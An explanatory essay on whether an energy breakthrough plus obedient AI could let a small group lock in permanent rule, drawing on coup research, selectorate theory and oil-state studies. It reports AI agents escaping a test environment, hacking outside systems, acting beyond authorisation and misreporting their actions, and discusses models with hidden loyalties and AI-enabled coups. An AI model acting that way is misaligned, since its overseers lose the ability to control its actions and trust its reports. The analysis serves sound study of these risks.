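# Energy breakthroughs and the entrenchment of rule by a small group with advanced AI

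## What is the risk, and what would have to be true for it to happen?

The hypothetical risk is that a small group that already commands obedient advanced AI acquires an energy source its rivals lack, uses it to gain economic and military superiority, and makes its rule permanent. In an invented example, a dozen officials in a large state direct AI systems that draft its laws, run its tax offices and fly its drones. The systems design a fusion plant that automated factories can build in three months, while other countries still need about three years to build any power plant. The officials ban export of the design and send the electricity to data centres, robot factories and arms works. Ten years later the state produces more than the rest of the world combined, and no election, mutiny or foreign army can remove the officials.

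The officials in this story have operator-aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably does what the people controlling it want, whether or not that is good for anyone else. The AI is also at or near artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning it can do essentially all the cognitive work that people do. A "ruling group" here means the few people at the top of a state, company or alliance, such as a junta or a company's board, together with the AI systems that carry out their orders.

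Energy matters to this risk because AI uses so much of it. *Power Couple?* (2026), an economic model of AI growth and clean-energy investment, starts from the premise that the supply of electricity now limits innovation. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the AI supply chain, describes grids that cannot connect new supply fast enough for the data centres waiting for it. A group that escaped this limit while its rivals did not would have some advantage even with today's AI.

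### From a lead to lock-in

Power concentration is a shift of economic, military, political or ideological power to a few actors whom the rest cannot check. Much power is already concentrated, but within limits. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, says that no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP and no company earns as much as 1%. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs call power concentration "extreme" only when AI enables a small group to acquire power, the group uses that power to disempower a majority of people, and the new order becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

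Four more terms describe how far a group has got. A temporary lead is an edge that rivals will close in time, such as a few years' sole use of a new reactor. A decisive strategic advantage is a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, quotes this definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term in 2014. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the technology required changes over time, since one that would have conquered the world of the year 1000 might achieve little now, and that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it. A state that could annihilate its rivals but would be destroyed in the exchange does not have a decisive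 strategic advantage.

Unlike a decisive advantage, which is only a capacity, a singleton is an arrangement of the world. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defined it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A singleton need not be a tyranny. A democratic world republic would be one, and Bostrom thought singletons could be good, bad or neutral. Lock-in is a state of affairs, such as a group's rule, that is very likely to last for a very long time.

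A decisive advantage, a singleton and lock-in can occur separately more easily than the scenario suggests. The holder of a decisive advantage may never use it. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd suspects that the people in charge of an order-following AGI might lack the nerve to take over the world, though he thinks a government would be more likely to try. A singleton could dissolve after a generation. Lock-in could also happen without a singleton, if two or three blocs with governments that can't be removed coexisted as rivals for centuries.

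### Three kinds of energy breakthrough

An energy breakthrough can make energy much cheaper, make capacity much faster to build, or make a much larger total supply available. One invention may do more than one of these, but each affects a rivalry in a different way and at a different time.

Cheaper energy lowers the cost of whatever uses it, in proportion to energy's share of that cost. If energy makes up a twentieth of the cost of a machine, free energy cuts that cost by a twentieth, at least until producers redesign their methods around the new price. In *Racing Towards Fusion and AI* (2025), Heninger, who worked in fusion before he turned to AI policy, argues that the effect of fusion likewise depends on its price. Fusion power at about the present price of electricity would replace other power plants and leave the rest of the economy much as it was. At a far lower price, it could transform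 industry, as cheap and abundant energy did in the industrial revolution. Nobody can yet say which will happen, because nobody knows how costs will change between the first plant and the thousandth.

A faster way to build power plants raises the rate at which a country's power supply can grow. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that new power plants and high-tech factories take one to three years to build, leaving aside permits. In an economy where robots build more robots, that delay limits how quickly the whole economy can double. As an illustration, suppose one country can double its power supply every year and its rival every two years. If they start with equal supplies, after six years the faster country has 64 times its original supply and the slower one has 8 times, an eightfold gap, even if electricity costs the same in both.

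A larger total energy supply raises the limit on growth, so it matters little until growth nears that limit, which on Earth is a long way off. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that humans produce energy equal to roughly 0.01% of the sunlight reaching the planet, and that the sunlight on less than 2% of the oceans or deserts would supply a hundred times present consumption. Heat would limit the use of fusion on Earth. If fusion plants released half as much power as the sunlight falling on Earth, about 5,000 times what humans produce now, they would warm the planet by about 25°C.

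Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, so far more is available in space. Forethought explains why this could matter for permanent rule. A country far ahead in technology will eventually reach the limits of what technology can do, and the others will then catch up. If it has taken most of the solar system's energy by then, the others can copy every machine it owns and still have far less energy to run them. Cheap energy and quick construction help a group get ahead, but it would need the larger supply to keep that lead after its inventions have spread.

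### The five links

For the scenario to come true, five claims have to hold together:

1. The group can rule with few people, because AI does the work of the soldiers, police and officials who might otherwise refuse.
2. The new source gives the group much more output or force.
3. The group can keep the source to itself.
4. The lead outruns rivals, who can neither match it by other means nor stop it in time.
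5. The group can make its rule last.

Any one of them can fail while the other four hold.

A small group can rule with few other people only if its machines don't need people to look after them. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that even dictators depend on a coalition of supporters who can desert them. If AI can fly the drones but people must repair them, the mechanics have bargaining power, and the group has to share the proceeds of its new energy source, however large they are.

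A new energy source adds little to output or military force if something other than energy is scarce. Ten times the electricity yields few extra chips when the chip plants are already running at capacity. According to Rodriguez's summary of an interview with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, whoever first builds a robot economy run by superintelligence gets unheard-of economic and military advantages. That may be right, but the advantage he describes comes from the robots and the AI. How much a new energy source would add to it depends on which input runs short first.

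Exclusive control of a technology has rarely lasted in peacetime. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which Heninger thinks is closest to a working fusion plant, makes its key material, a superconducting tape for magnets, available to competing firms. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Scott Alexander suggests that Edison may have won the "race" for electricity and got rich, but the overall balance of power didn't change, and every developed country now has electricity. The analogy is limited because Edison sold into a market and had no wish to keep electric light from foreigners. A group that has seized a state and runs its economy through obedient AI could ban the sales that usually spread technology. Forethought names such a takeover as one of the few ways this kind of ban might come about.

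Keeping a breakthrough secret does not guarantee that a country will outgrow its rivals. They can build more of the energy technology they already have, or pool their economies. In a toy case from Forethought, larger economies grow faster and the leading country starts with 25% of world output. If the countries producing the other 75% trade with one another as a bloc, the bloc pulls ahead. Rivals could also bomb the new plants, a possibility Forethought's essay deliberately leaves out.

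Even if everything else succeeds, the dozen officials' rule may not last, because they may quarrel and they will age. Stead and Hobbs observe that leadership has often changed hands because a leader died or a society's values slowly shifted. Defeating foreign rivals doesn't prevent either of these.

### How the odds combine

Suppose each of the five links has a 50% chance of holding, given that the ones before it have held. The chance of the whole chain holding is then 0.5 to the fifth power, or about 3%. At 80% a link it would be about 33%, and at 20% about 0.03%. These figures only illustrate the arithmetic. They also depend on the number of links, since splitting the same story into ten links with a 50% chance each would give about 0.1%.

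Each 50% is the chance that a link holds given that the earlier ones have held, a condition that is easy to forget. If 50% is instead the chance of each link taken by itself, multiplying is valid only if the links are independent. These are not, because the size of the group's lead in AI affects nearly all of them. For example, there might be two equally likely scenarios. In one, the group's AI is far ahead of everyone else's and each link independently has a 90% chance of holding. In the other, the AI systems are evenly matched and each link independently has a 10% chance. Each link's average chance is still 50%, but the chance that all five hold is half of 0.9⁵ plus half of 0.1⁵, or about 30%. That is nearly ten times the 3% obtained by multiplying the five 50% chances together.

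One link can also make another less likely. A power plant simple enough for factories to build in months may be simple enough for a spy to copy, in which case the energy sources that help growth most would be among the hardest to keep secret. If every source good enough to matter also leaked, the five links could never all hold, however plausible each looked alone. If each link has a 50% chance of holding, the chance that all five hold could be anywhere from zero to 50%, so most of the argument has to be about how the links depend on one another.

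Even if one of these conditions fails, a group with loyal AI might still entrench itself using ordinary power stations. The scenario concerns how much a new energy source would add to that danger.

### Who has argued the whole

The parts of this argument belong to separate literatures: political science on coalitions and oil states, economics on growth, the history of weapons and industries, and recent work on AI-enabled coups and lock-in. A few authors come close to combining them, but each leaves something out.

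Bostrom outlined the basic scenario in 2005. A state, an elite group or an individual gains a decisive technological advantage, uses it to stop others catching up, and may form a perpetually stable singleton. His examples were superintelligence and molecular nanotechnology (building objects molecule by molecule), but not energy. MacAskill and Moorhouse include energy, warning that first movers could turn a temporary advantage into permanent dominance by securing power-generation sites before others see their importance, or by putting vast solar farms on the high seas or in space. They also discuss loyal automated armies and the locking-in of values, but they list these as separate dangers among many and don't connect them in a single sequence.

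Forethought's essay comes closest to setting out a sequence of events. A small group stages a coup, obedient AI gives it control of the economy, and it blocks the spread of technology. Its country outgrows the rest of the world, and the group then makes that lead permanent by taking the solar system's energy. The essay is explicitly speculative and says little about how the group would keep its hold at home. In this version, energy comes last and preserves an existing lead, whereas in the case of the dozen officials it creates the lead. Forethought's version therefore requires less of the new energy source but more of the earlier steps.

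### Why aligned AI does not remove the risk

Much work on AI safety aims at systems that do what their operators intend. Success would greatly reduce the danger that AI seizes power for itself, but it would also give a small group the obedient AI that this scenario starts from. A soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd and a clerk can deliberately lose a file, but operator-aligned AI, by definition, does neither. 80,000 Hours notes that some of the dynamics that could let misaligned AI take power could also let the humans controlling AI do so. A system built to refuse unlawful orders could disobey its operators, so it would not be aligned to them in the sense used here.

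In his essay, Alexander objects that the group could not have both overwhelming superiority and an AI that obeys it. He thinks a lead in AI becomes unassailable only if the technology leaps ahead almost overnight, which would leave no time to correct the AI at one level before it reached the next, so it would not do what its owners want. Kokotajlo similarly expects the robot economy to end by default in a takeover by the AI. The objection is strong if the leap is sudden. It is weaker if the lead grows over several years of faster construction, because the group would have time to test its systems, though its rivals would have the same time.

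Alexander also doubts that it would matter much who won. He argues that a true technological explosion would create so much surplus that any ruler short of an active sadist could let everyone live well, though he admits that this exception matters a great deal. Even if he is right about the surplus, people would live well only as long as the ruler allowed it, and they would have no way to replace the ruler.

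## How could a small group rule with AI in place of people?

Every ruler depends on other people to carry out orders. Police have to make arrests, clerks have to collect taxes, and colonels have to believe that the other colonels will stay loyal. The scenario's first claim is that AI could do enough of this work for a dozen people to rule a large country without bargaining with anyone else. Most writing on the subject is about AI-enabled coups, in which a small group seizes power by using AI for work that once needed many human supporters. Keeping power requires a different kind of help, because a government needs the work of millions of people for as long as it lasts, while a coup may need a few battalions for a few days.

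### Why rulers have needed other people

In *Seizing power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh drew on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and a dataset of 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000. He concluded that a military coup is a coordination game, a situation in which each person wants to do whatever the others are doing. Suppose ten commanders all dislike the government but care most about ending up on the winning side. All ten will defend the government if each expects the others to defend it, and all ten will desert it if each expects the others to desert, even though their opinion of the government is the same in both cases.

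According to Good Authority's book review *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*, plotters succeed by convincing the army that almost everyone in it already supports them. Seizing the main radio station is one way to do this. Tom Davidson, who studies AI-enabled coups at Forethought, told Daniel Filan in the interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* that a tenth of an army can be enough. The other soldiers may prefer the old government, but it falls if they never find out that they are the majority.

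A coup can fail because its leaders expect their subordinates to refuse orders, even if no one has refused yet. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) retells Singh's account of Moscow in 1991, where the plotters against Gorbachev had far more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters. Yeltsin's side spread the story that large numbers of soldiers were abandoning the plotters. The plotters became almost certain that their troops would not obey, so they called off the attack on parliament, and the coup collapsed.

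Orbach, a historian, accepts much of Singh's theory but thinks it neglects ideology. In Germany in July 1944, officers on both sides assumed that soldiers would not turn against Hitler while he lived, so the plot failed once they learned he had survived the bomb. In Tokyo in February 1936, rebel officers lost their remaining support when the emperor, whose authority they considered divine, ordered the army to put them down. Orbach also points to Turkey in 2016, where the plotters captured a television station, but President Erdoğan addressed the country through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the tanks. If Orbach is right, a ruler needs followers who think he is legitimate as well as followers who expect him to win.

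Selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), explains how the number of supporters a ruler needs affects how the ruler rewards them. The selectorate is everyone who could have a part in choosing the ruler. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the ruler needs to stay in office. A ruler with a small coalition can buy its support with private rewards, such as contracts and villas. A ruler who needs millions of supporters can't afford such rewards for each of them and does better to provide roads, courts and schools.

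A simplified version of the model, with private rewards only, shows why small coalitions can be cheap. Let the selectorate have S members and the coalition W. A challenger can offer each defector an equal share of the whole of the first year's revenue. After that the challenger will pay no more than the present ruler does and will choose the coalition afresh, so a defector has only a W/S chance of a place in it. If supporters value next year's income at a fraction d of this year's, the ruler can keep them by paying out this share of revenue:

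(1 − d) / (1 − d × W/S)

With d at 0.9, a ruler who needs 1,000 supporters out of 100,000 candidates has to pay out about 10% of revenue, while one who needs 90,000 of them has to pay out about 53%. The first ruler can pay less because the supporters are easy to replace and would probably lose their places under anyone else. If the coalition shrinks further, the share stays close to 10%. If AI made every supporter unnecessary, the ruler would no longer have to pay anyone, and a challenger would have no supporters to bribe. Replacing the last few indispensable people could therefore matter more to a ruler than replacing the first hundred thousand.

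### Three ways AI could take the place of supporters

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at strategy, weapons development and cyber offence, and that can run robots able to replace soldiers. They stress that such AI is far beyond what existed in 2025. They name three things that would make a coup more likely: an AI workforce openly loyal to a leader, AI with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

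An openly loyal AI workforce puts a particular leader's instructions first. The authors don't expect this by default, since armies and governments will be under pressure to make their AI follow the law, but they think ordinary decisions could still lead to it. In one example, an army facing a foreign threat hurries to buy robots and has them trained to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. Nobody involved needs to be planning a coup at the time. In government offices, loyal AI would replace officials who can now stall, resign or talk to the press. It would also let a state use legal powers it lacks the staff to exercise, such as prosecuting every opponent for minor offences.

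Loyal machines would change the coordination game because plotters would not have to persuade them. A robot has no career to protect and no stake in which side wins. Davidson told Filan that a coup could succeed if 10% of military AI were loyal to the plotters and the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis. The human officers would then face a force that was certain to fight, which would give them good reason to expect it to win.

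AI with a hidden loyalty would appear to serve an institution while working for someone else. Davidson and his co-authors worry most about AI that helps to build its successors, because it could pass its loyalty on to each new generation until an army bought a system that had it. Researchers have already trained models that conceal an aim until they can act on it. According to Forethought, such deception was still basic and easy to discover in 2025, and putting it into a prominent model would have taken too much work by too many people to stay secret. Automated research would reduce the number of people needed. But tests for hidden aims will improve too, and Davidson and his co-authors leave open whether the tests will improve faster than the methods of hiding those aims. Their argument about hidden loyalty relies more on forecasts than their argument about open loyalty does.

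Davidson and his co-authors expect access to the most advanced AI to narrow, which would make it harder for rivals to use their own AI to resist a plot. Rising costs could leave fewer companies developing the most advanced models, and a government might merge those that remain. Inside a company, AI could take over the work of the researchers who now use the newest models, leaving only a few executives with access. There is already a mild example, though it is far from sole use by one executive. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI would limit the release of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, because of concerns about hacking. There are good safety reasons for such a limit, but it leaves a powerful capability with fewer people.

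Any of these can help bring about the others. A chief executive whose AI staff openly obeyed him could have them build hidden loyalties into products, and a president with better AI than anyone else could use it to plan how to get loyal systems into the army.

### Head of state, military command or AI company

A head of state already has legal authority and can act in the open. He can argue that military machines should obey the commander-in-chief, as soldiers are supposed to. Davidson thinks this would violate the intention of the US Constitution, but he isn't confident that the text forbids it, since its writers had never imagined a robot army. He also thinks a president with loyal military AI would need no brilliant strategy, because nobody could force him to stop. The hard part is getting that AI, because the president has to obtain it from companies and then deploy it despite resistance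 from courts, legislators and his own officials, all of whom can see what he is doing. In an autocracy most of that resistance is already gone, and Davidson thinks the risk is very large in China and Russia.

Generals command an army, but they need their subordinates' cooperation as long as the army consists of people. Singh found that coups led by senior generals succeed more often than those led by junior officers, which Orbach attributes to senior generals' greater control over what the rest of the army believes. Automation could strengthen generals by reducing the number of colonels they need, provided the machines take orders from them. If the machines instead take orders directly from the head of state, generals lose their power to refuse. They would also depend on outside suppliers for AI that they might not be able to inspect properly.

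An AI company has the AI from the start but lacks an army and any right to govern. Filan asked why arms manufacturers, with all their weapons, don't stage coups. Davidson answered that weapons need soldiers, who are committed to the rule of law, and that several manufacturers would have to conspire. Military AI would replace the soldiers, and a single dominant AI company would have no need to conspire with others. Companies have occasionally brought about coups. Davidson's example is the original "banana republic", a poor country where an American fruit company arranged a coup to suit its interests. That company still relied on soldiers to carry out the coup. Filan also brought up Yevgeny Prigozhin, the head of a Russian mercenary company, who marched on Moscow with his own fighters but then gave up.

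Unlike a president, the company would have to keep its plan secret. If it trained a model to be secretly loyal, someone might test a stored copy five years later and expose the plot. Davidson also doubts that one chatbot-like system will ever run a whole army. He expects hundreds of specialised systems in hundreds of kinds of equipment, with contractors reviewing the designs and security staff already watching for foreign spies. Secretly controlling all of these systems might be impossible.

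Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, a number he called "very made up". It shows how seriously he takes the risk but is too speculative to use in calculations. The dozen officials in the invented example would have the head of state's advantages, since they could use the law to control exports and building permits. They would still need an AI company's cooperation. An alliance would give each side what it lacked, but either could betray the other.

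### Do AI systems obey their operators?

A ruling group could do without human supporters only if its AI were operator-aligned, and several incidents in 2026 suggest that this is hard to achieve. In July, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with software tools) broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform used by AI developers. More than 1,000 agents were involved, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. Fortune reported that OpenAI learned of the attack only a week later. OpenAI then paused much of its model development for two weeks to strengthen its defences, Seetharaman reported.

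According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, the agents reached outside systems while trying to complete their assignment; they had not set out to rebel. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* mentions another incident, in which an OpenAI model accessed a database of Australia's health system. In September another agent got through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions, and the company paused any training, evaluation or other use of its most capable models that involved tools.

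Later that month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model did not accurately disclose what it had done in some internal tests, and that it tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". The model had also become better at finishing difficult tasks, and Jain told the *Wall Street Journal* that it is hard to make an agent push through obstacles and also stay within its limits. A ruler would face the same problem, because they would want agents that are both persistent and obedient.

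The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra in simulated computer networks. Eastern Eye reports how often the models carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that others will install. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. GPT-5.5 completed none in a smaller set of tests. In some runs Astra carried on after being told that anything not listed was out of bounds. It sometimes reasoned that an action was outside its permission, then took it anyway on the grounds that it was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

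The institute cautioned that OpenAI's usual safeguards were off and that Astra may have behaved differently because it recognised that it was in a simulation. So 29.2% is not the rate at which Astra disobeys in ordinary use. Still, a system that can state a limit correctly and then ignore it does not meet the definition of operator-aligned AI.

In these failures, the agents did more than their operators wanted and sometimes gave a false account of it, whereas a soldier who won't fire on a crowd does less than he was ordered to. A ruling group's agents could attack a foreign power without being told to, and the group might not find out for a week. Such failures offer the population little protection, because an agent that reasons its way around the limits of a task may also reason its way around a rule against following unlawful orders.

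Obedience also has several parts, which don't all improve together. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as much more resistant than GPT-5.6 Sol to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. OpenAI had thus become better at stopping users from getting forbidden help, but its agents still strayed from their tasks. The company monitors everything the model does, including its written reasoning, and requires an alignment test before staff may use it. A ruling group would need similar monitoring, and would have to trust the people or machines that did it.

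All this evidence concerns the models of one company, OpenAI, in one year, and the company is working on the faults. But it shows that more capable AI isn't automatically obedient. The ruling group would need a solution to a problem that a leading laboratory had not solved by the autumn of 2026.

### Could the group lose power to its own AI?

If the AI only seems obedient, it may later remove the group from power. Filan put this to Davidson as a reason why company bosses might not attempt a coup. A boss who trains an AI to hide its loyalty to him has learned that AI can hide loyalties, so he should wonder whether it is hiding another one from him. He already has a comfortable life, and even if he were 95% sure of the AI's loyalty, a coup would carry a 5% chance of handing the world to the AI.

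Davidson replied that an AI able to deceive need not want to deceive its maker. The company could train the AI to pass outsiders' tests but keep for itself harder tests that the AI hadn't been trained to pass. He also expects companies to be able to create hidden loyalties before AI can scheme unaided. Many AI systems could work together on how to hide a loyalty and then train a model to do it, whereas a scheming model would have to work out the whole deception alone and get it right without practice. And if a company has already accepted some risk of misalignment to sell its AI, he doesn't see why adding a hidden loyalty would raise that risk much.

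Filan answered that a plotter would have to spread the AI further and faster than he otherwise would, especially into the army. Davidson said he had not thought of this and agreed that it offers some hope. A company that feared its own AI too much to give it weapons could not use it for a coup. Davidson still expected companies to deploy their AI widely because they would not be very worried.

Davidson argues that a head of state who knew his AI was misaligned would be foolish to give it an army, but one who wrongly believed it was aligned would go ahead, and the coup would succeed until the AI removed him. If so, misalignment would change who rules in the end, but the old constitution would still be overthrown. In the energy scenario, the group might gain the new energy source and a lead over other countries, then lose both to its AI.

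Davidson's 2025 reply works best for misalignment that nobody notices. The failures of 2026 became known within weeks and were widely reported, so a cautious group would now have more reason to wait. OpenAI could respond by halting its training runs, but a group halfway through seizing a state might have no safe way to stop.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

If AI replaces people who could refuse orders, designers might preserve that check by building AI that can refuse them too. Among other countermeasures, Davidson and his co-authors recommend training AI to follow the law and to reject orders that would help a coup. This would be a change for armies because, according to Forethought, existing military AI follows instructions and relies on its human operators to make sure those instructions are legal.

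The law is often unclear in a constitutional crisis. A president and a court may each claim that the other is acting illegally, and a drone may not have enough information to tell who is right. It could do what it predicts a committee or court would decide, but then the judges could stage a coup themselves. Soldiers would ignore a supreme court that awarded itself the presidency, but an AI trained to defer to the court would obey it. Davidson suggests having the AI predict what the judges would say if they were acting in good faith. The difficulty is then deciding what good faith means, although he thinks AI could handle such a vague instruction about as well as people do.

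Filan raised the opposite worry, that law-abiding AI could make a country too stable. The United States began with an illegal break from Britain, and AI loyal to British law would presumably have helped to suppress it. Davidson agreed that automating an army settles such questions in advance, whether or not anyone has thought about them.

AI that refuses illegal orders limits a small group mainly if it is in place before the group takes power. It could then stop a president from using the army against the legislature, for example. Once a group controls the legislature and the courts, it can make its wishes law, and the same AI will carry them out. The group can also have engineers retrain the AI, unless some of them refuse.

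### Whom the group would still need

In *The Sources of Social Power* (1986), the sociologist Michael Mann distinguished four sources of power: ideological, economic, military and political. Each works through its own networks of people, and a ruler who is strong in one may have to bargain with those who control another. AI would replace the people in some of these networks faster than in others.

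Mann defines political power as a state's central regulation of a territory, and much of that regulation is office work. AI that can assess taxes, draft rules and read reports could replace officials before robots can replace soldiers. Mann also distinguished a state's despotic power, its ability to act without consulting society, from its infrastructural power, its ability to carry out its decisions throughout the country. Rulers have usually had to employ more officials to extend their infrastructural power, and depending on those officials' cooperation then limited their despotic power. AI officials could increase both kinds of power at once.

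Autonomous weapons could fight without pilots or infantry and still depend on people to make ammunition, move fuel and replace worn parts. A coup can succeed with a few battalions, so a group might seize power long before it could supply an army without human help.

The group would need people longest for economic power, which comes from producing and exchanging goods. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, which mass production might bring below $1. But robots would have to improve a great deal to match people at all physical tasks. Until then, people would still have to repair power lines and clean the machines in chip factories. The group would also need people abroad, because a single country rarely makes every part that its AI and power stations need, and foreign suppliers can refuse to deliver without fear of arrest.

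Ideological power depends on what people believe and which customs they share. AI can write propaganda and may be very good at it, but people still have to believe it. How much their belief matters depends on the other three sources of power. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back after discontent spread through society, because the country could not function without people's cooperation. He argues that sufficiently powerful AI could replace those people as well. Until AI can do that, the group needs enough people to think that the group has a right to rule, or at least that resistance is hopeless.

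The group would also need allies at the top. An AI that obeys "the dozen officials" needs a rule for what to do when they disagree, and whoever can change that rule has power over the other eleven. Davidson and his co-authors point out that, after a coup, a leader could replace even his closest supporters with AI. His supporters can foresee this, which gives them a reason not to help him take power.

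A ruler who depends on only a few people may still have to pay them a lot. In the simplified selectorate model, the ruler's costs depend on how easily he can replace his supporters. Suppose AI has replaced a million soldiers and clerks, but the group still needs 40 engineers whom nobody else can replace. The number of supporters the ruler needs (W) and the number he can choose from (S) are then both 40, so W/S is 1 and the formula gives the engineers a share of 100%. A challenger could offer them everything and would have to keep all of them on afterwards, so the ruler has to match the offer. In practice, rulers also use force, as Stalin did when he had the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev work on a bomber as a prisoner. Stalin needed human guards to hold Tupolev, whereas a group with loyal machines could use those instead.

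## Does a ruler who controls the energy supply need the people less?

Rulers need people for money as well as for obedience. A government that taxes wages has a reason to keep its workers healthy, educated and willing to work. If its money came from natural resources such as oil instead, it would lose less by neglecting them. Political scientists have studied this possibility for fifty years in countries that export oil. Their findings are the closest available evidence on how a ruling group might treat its people if it had a rich energy source of its own.

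### How a resource replaces the taxpayer

Oil states live on rent, which here means income above the cost of production. If a barrel costs $10 to pump and sells for $70, the other $60 is rent. A rentier state lives on income from a resource instead of taxes on its people's work. In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Smith and Waldner trace the idea to a 1970 essay on Iran by Hossein Mahdavy. He observed that oil production had little connection with the rest of the economy, and that a government with oil could expand without taxing its citizens. It could then afford to bribe some opponents and coerce the rest. Later writers spoke of "no representation without taxation", reversing the slogan of the American Revolution.

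Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, distinguished three ways oil could do so. In the first, the rentier effect, a government uses oil money to relieve pressure for democracy. It can tax lightly, so that people care less about how it spends, hand out jobs and contracts, and stop independent groups, such as a merchant class, from forming. In the second, the repression effect, oil pays for soldiers and police. An oil boom in the Republic of Congo in the 1990s, for example, paid for a larger army and a special presidential guard. The third, the modernisation effect, needs no action by the ruler. Oil can make a country rich without moving its people into education and skilled jobs, where they would learn to organise and become harder to replace.

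Not everyone accepts the argument about taxes. Ross quotes John Waterbury, a Middle East specialist, who found that heavy taxation had caused revolts in the region but little demand for democracy.

### What the oil data show

Ross tested the theory on 113 states between 1971 and 1997, comparing each state's democracy score, from 0 to 10, with the value of its fuel exports as a share of GDP five years earlier. He allowed for income, religion, membership of the OECD (a group of mostly rich industrial countries) and how democratic the state had been before. A state as reliant on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait, where fuel exports came to about 45% of GDP, lost 1.5 points. Other minerals had a similar effect, but food and other farm exports did not. This fits the theory, because farming employs many people and most of the income goes to private sellers.

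The evidence for the mechanisms was weaker. When Ross accounted for how much revenue each government raised from personal and corporate taxes, the apparent effect of oil shrank by 17%, as it should if light taxation explains part of it. Accounting for military spending shrank it by 6%, and most of the effect remained unexplained.

Ross also reported, in a footnote, that oil had no significant effect in a fixed-effects model, which in essence compares each country with itself over time. This removes the influence of anything permanent about a country, such as its geography or colonial history, that might have made it both an oil exporter and an autocracy.

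Haber and Menaldo (2011) based *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* on comparisons of this kind, using records going back to 1800. Of the 53 resource-reliant countries they examined, eight tended to be less democratic when resource income was higher, as the theory predicts. Another 19 tended to be more democratic when it was higher, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern. In a statistical model covering 163 countries, higher oil income was associated with more democracy.

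In *The Big Oil Change* (2014), Andersen and Ross reanalysed the same data and argued that most of those two centuries were irrelevant. Before 1918, no country produced $100 worth of oil per person a year, their threshold for a significant amount, and only four did in 1949. Foreign companies also kept most of the rent until the 1970s, when many governments nationalised their oil industries. They cite an estimate that governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, the other countries did so at more than twice the oil producers' rate. When Andersen and Ross counted only countries with at least $500 worth of oil per person as producers, the difference was fivefold.

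They also objected to judging oil states only against their own past. Oil states became somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but countries without oil became much more so. If the two groups were otherwise similar, oil may still have slowed the oil states' move toward democracy.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score over five years by about 1 point out of 100 if the change came in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it came in 1984. Andersen and Ross say they can't prove that nationalisation caused the change. They estimate that oil explains about 3% of the variation in democracy within oil-producing countries after 1984. They think their model understates the effect because it combines dictatorships, which oil seems to preserve, with democracies, which it seems not to affect on average.

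Researchers still disagree about how general the pattern is. Ross (2015) reviewed the field and concluded that there is robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes last longer. Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, combined the results of earlier studies and found that oil is associated with less democracy, though the association varied notably between regions and institutions. Brooks and Kurtz, in *Oil "Rents" and Political Development*, think the field may be further from agreement than it was a decade earlier.

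Smith and Waldner argue that the curse, if it exists, is mostly confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that even there the statistics may be misleading. Some of these monarchies are tiny, and oil may be part of the reason they became separate states. If a larger neighbour had absorbed a similar principality that had no oil, that principality would be missing from the comparison. *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics* (2020) sets out this problem formally. Indonesia and Mexico were major oil producers and long-standing dictatorships, yet both became democracies at the end of the twentieth century. Swenson and Schmoll conclude in *Ballots over Barrels* that Guyana's recent, very large oil discovery has not fundamentally changed its politics.

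The ruling group in the energy scenario would already be in power when its new energy source arrived, so the most relevant claim is that a windfall helps an autocracy survive. The evidence for this is better than the evidence that oil turns democracies into dictatorships. *Resource curse or resource blessing* (2020), a University of Sussex account of research by Sambit Bhattacharyya and colleagues, reports that major discoveries help keep autocrats in power. The researchers studied how news of a discovery, which usually comes years before the money, affects a country's politics.

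But oil money has not made autocrats safe. The Shah of Iran spent much of his huge oil revenue on his army, and a revolution still overthrew him in 1979. The sociologist Theda Skocpol argued that because he could rely on oil, he had not ruled in alliance with any independent social class, so no such class had much reason to defend him when the crisis came.

### Who can stop the supply?

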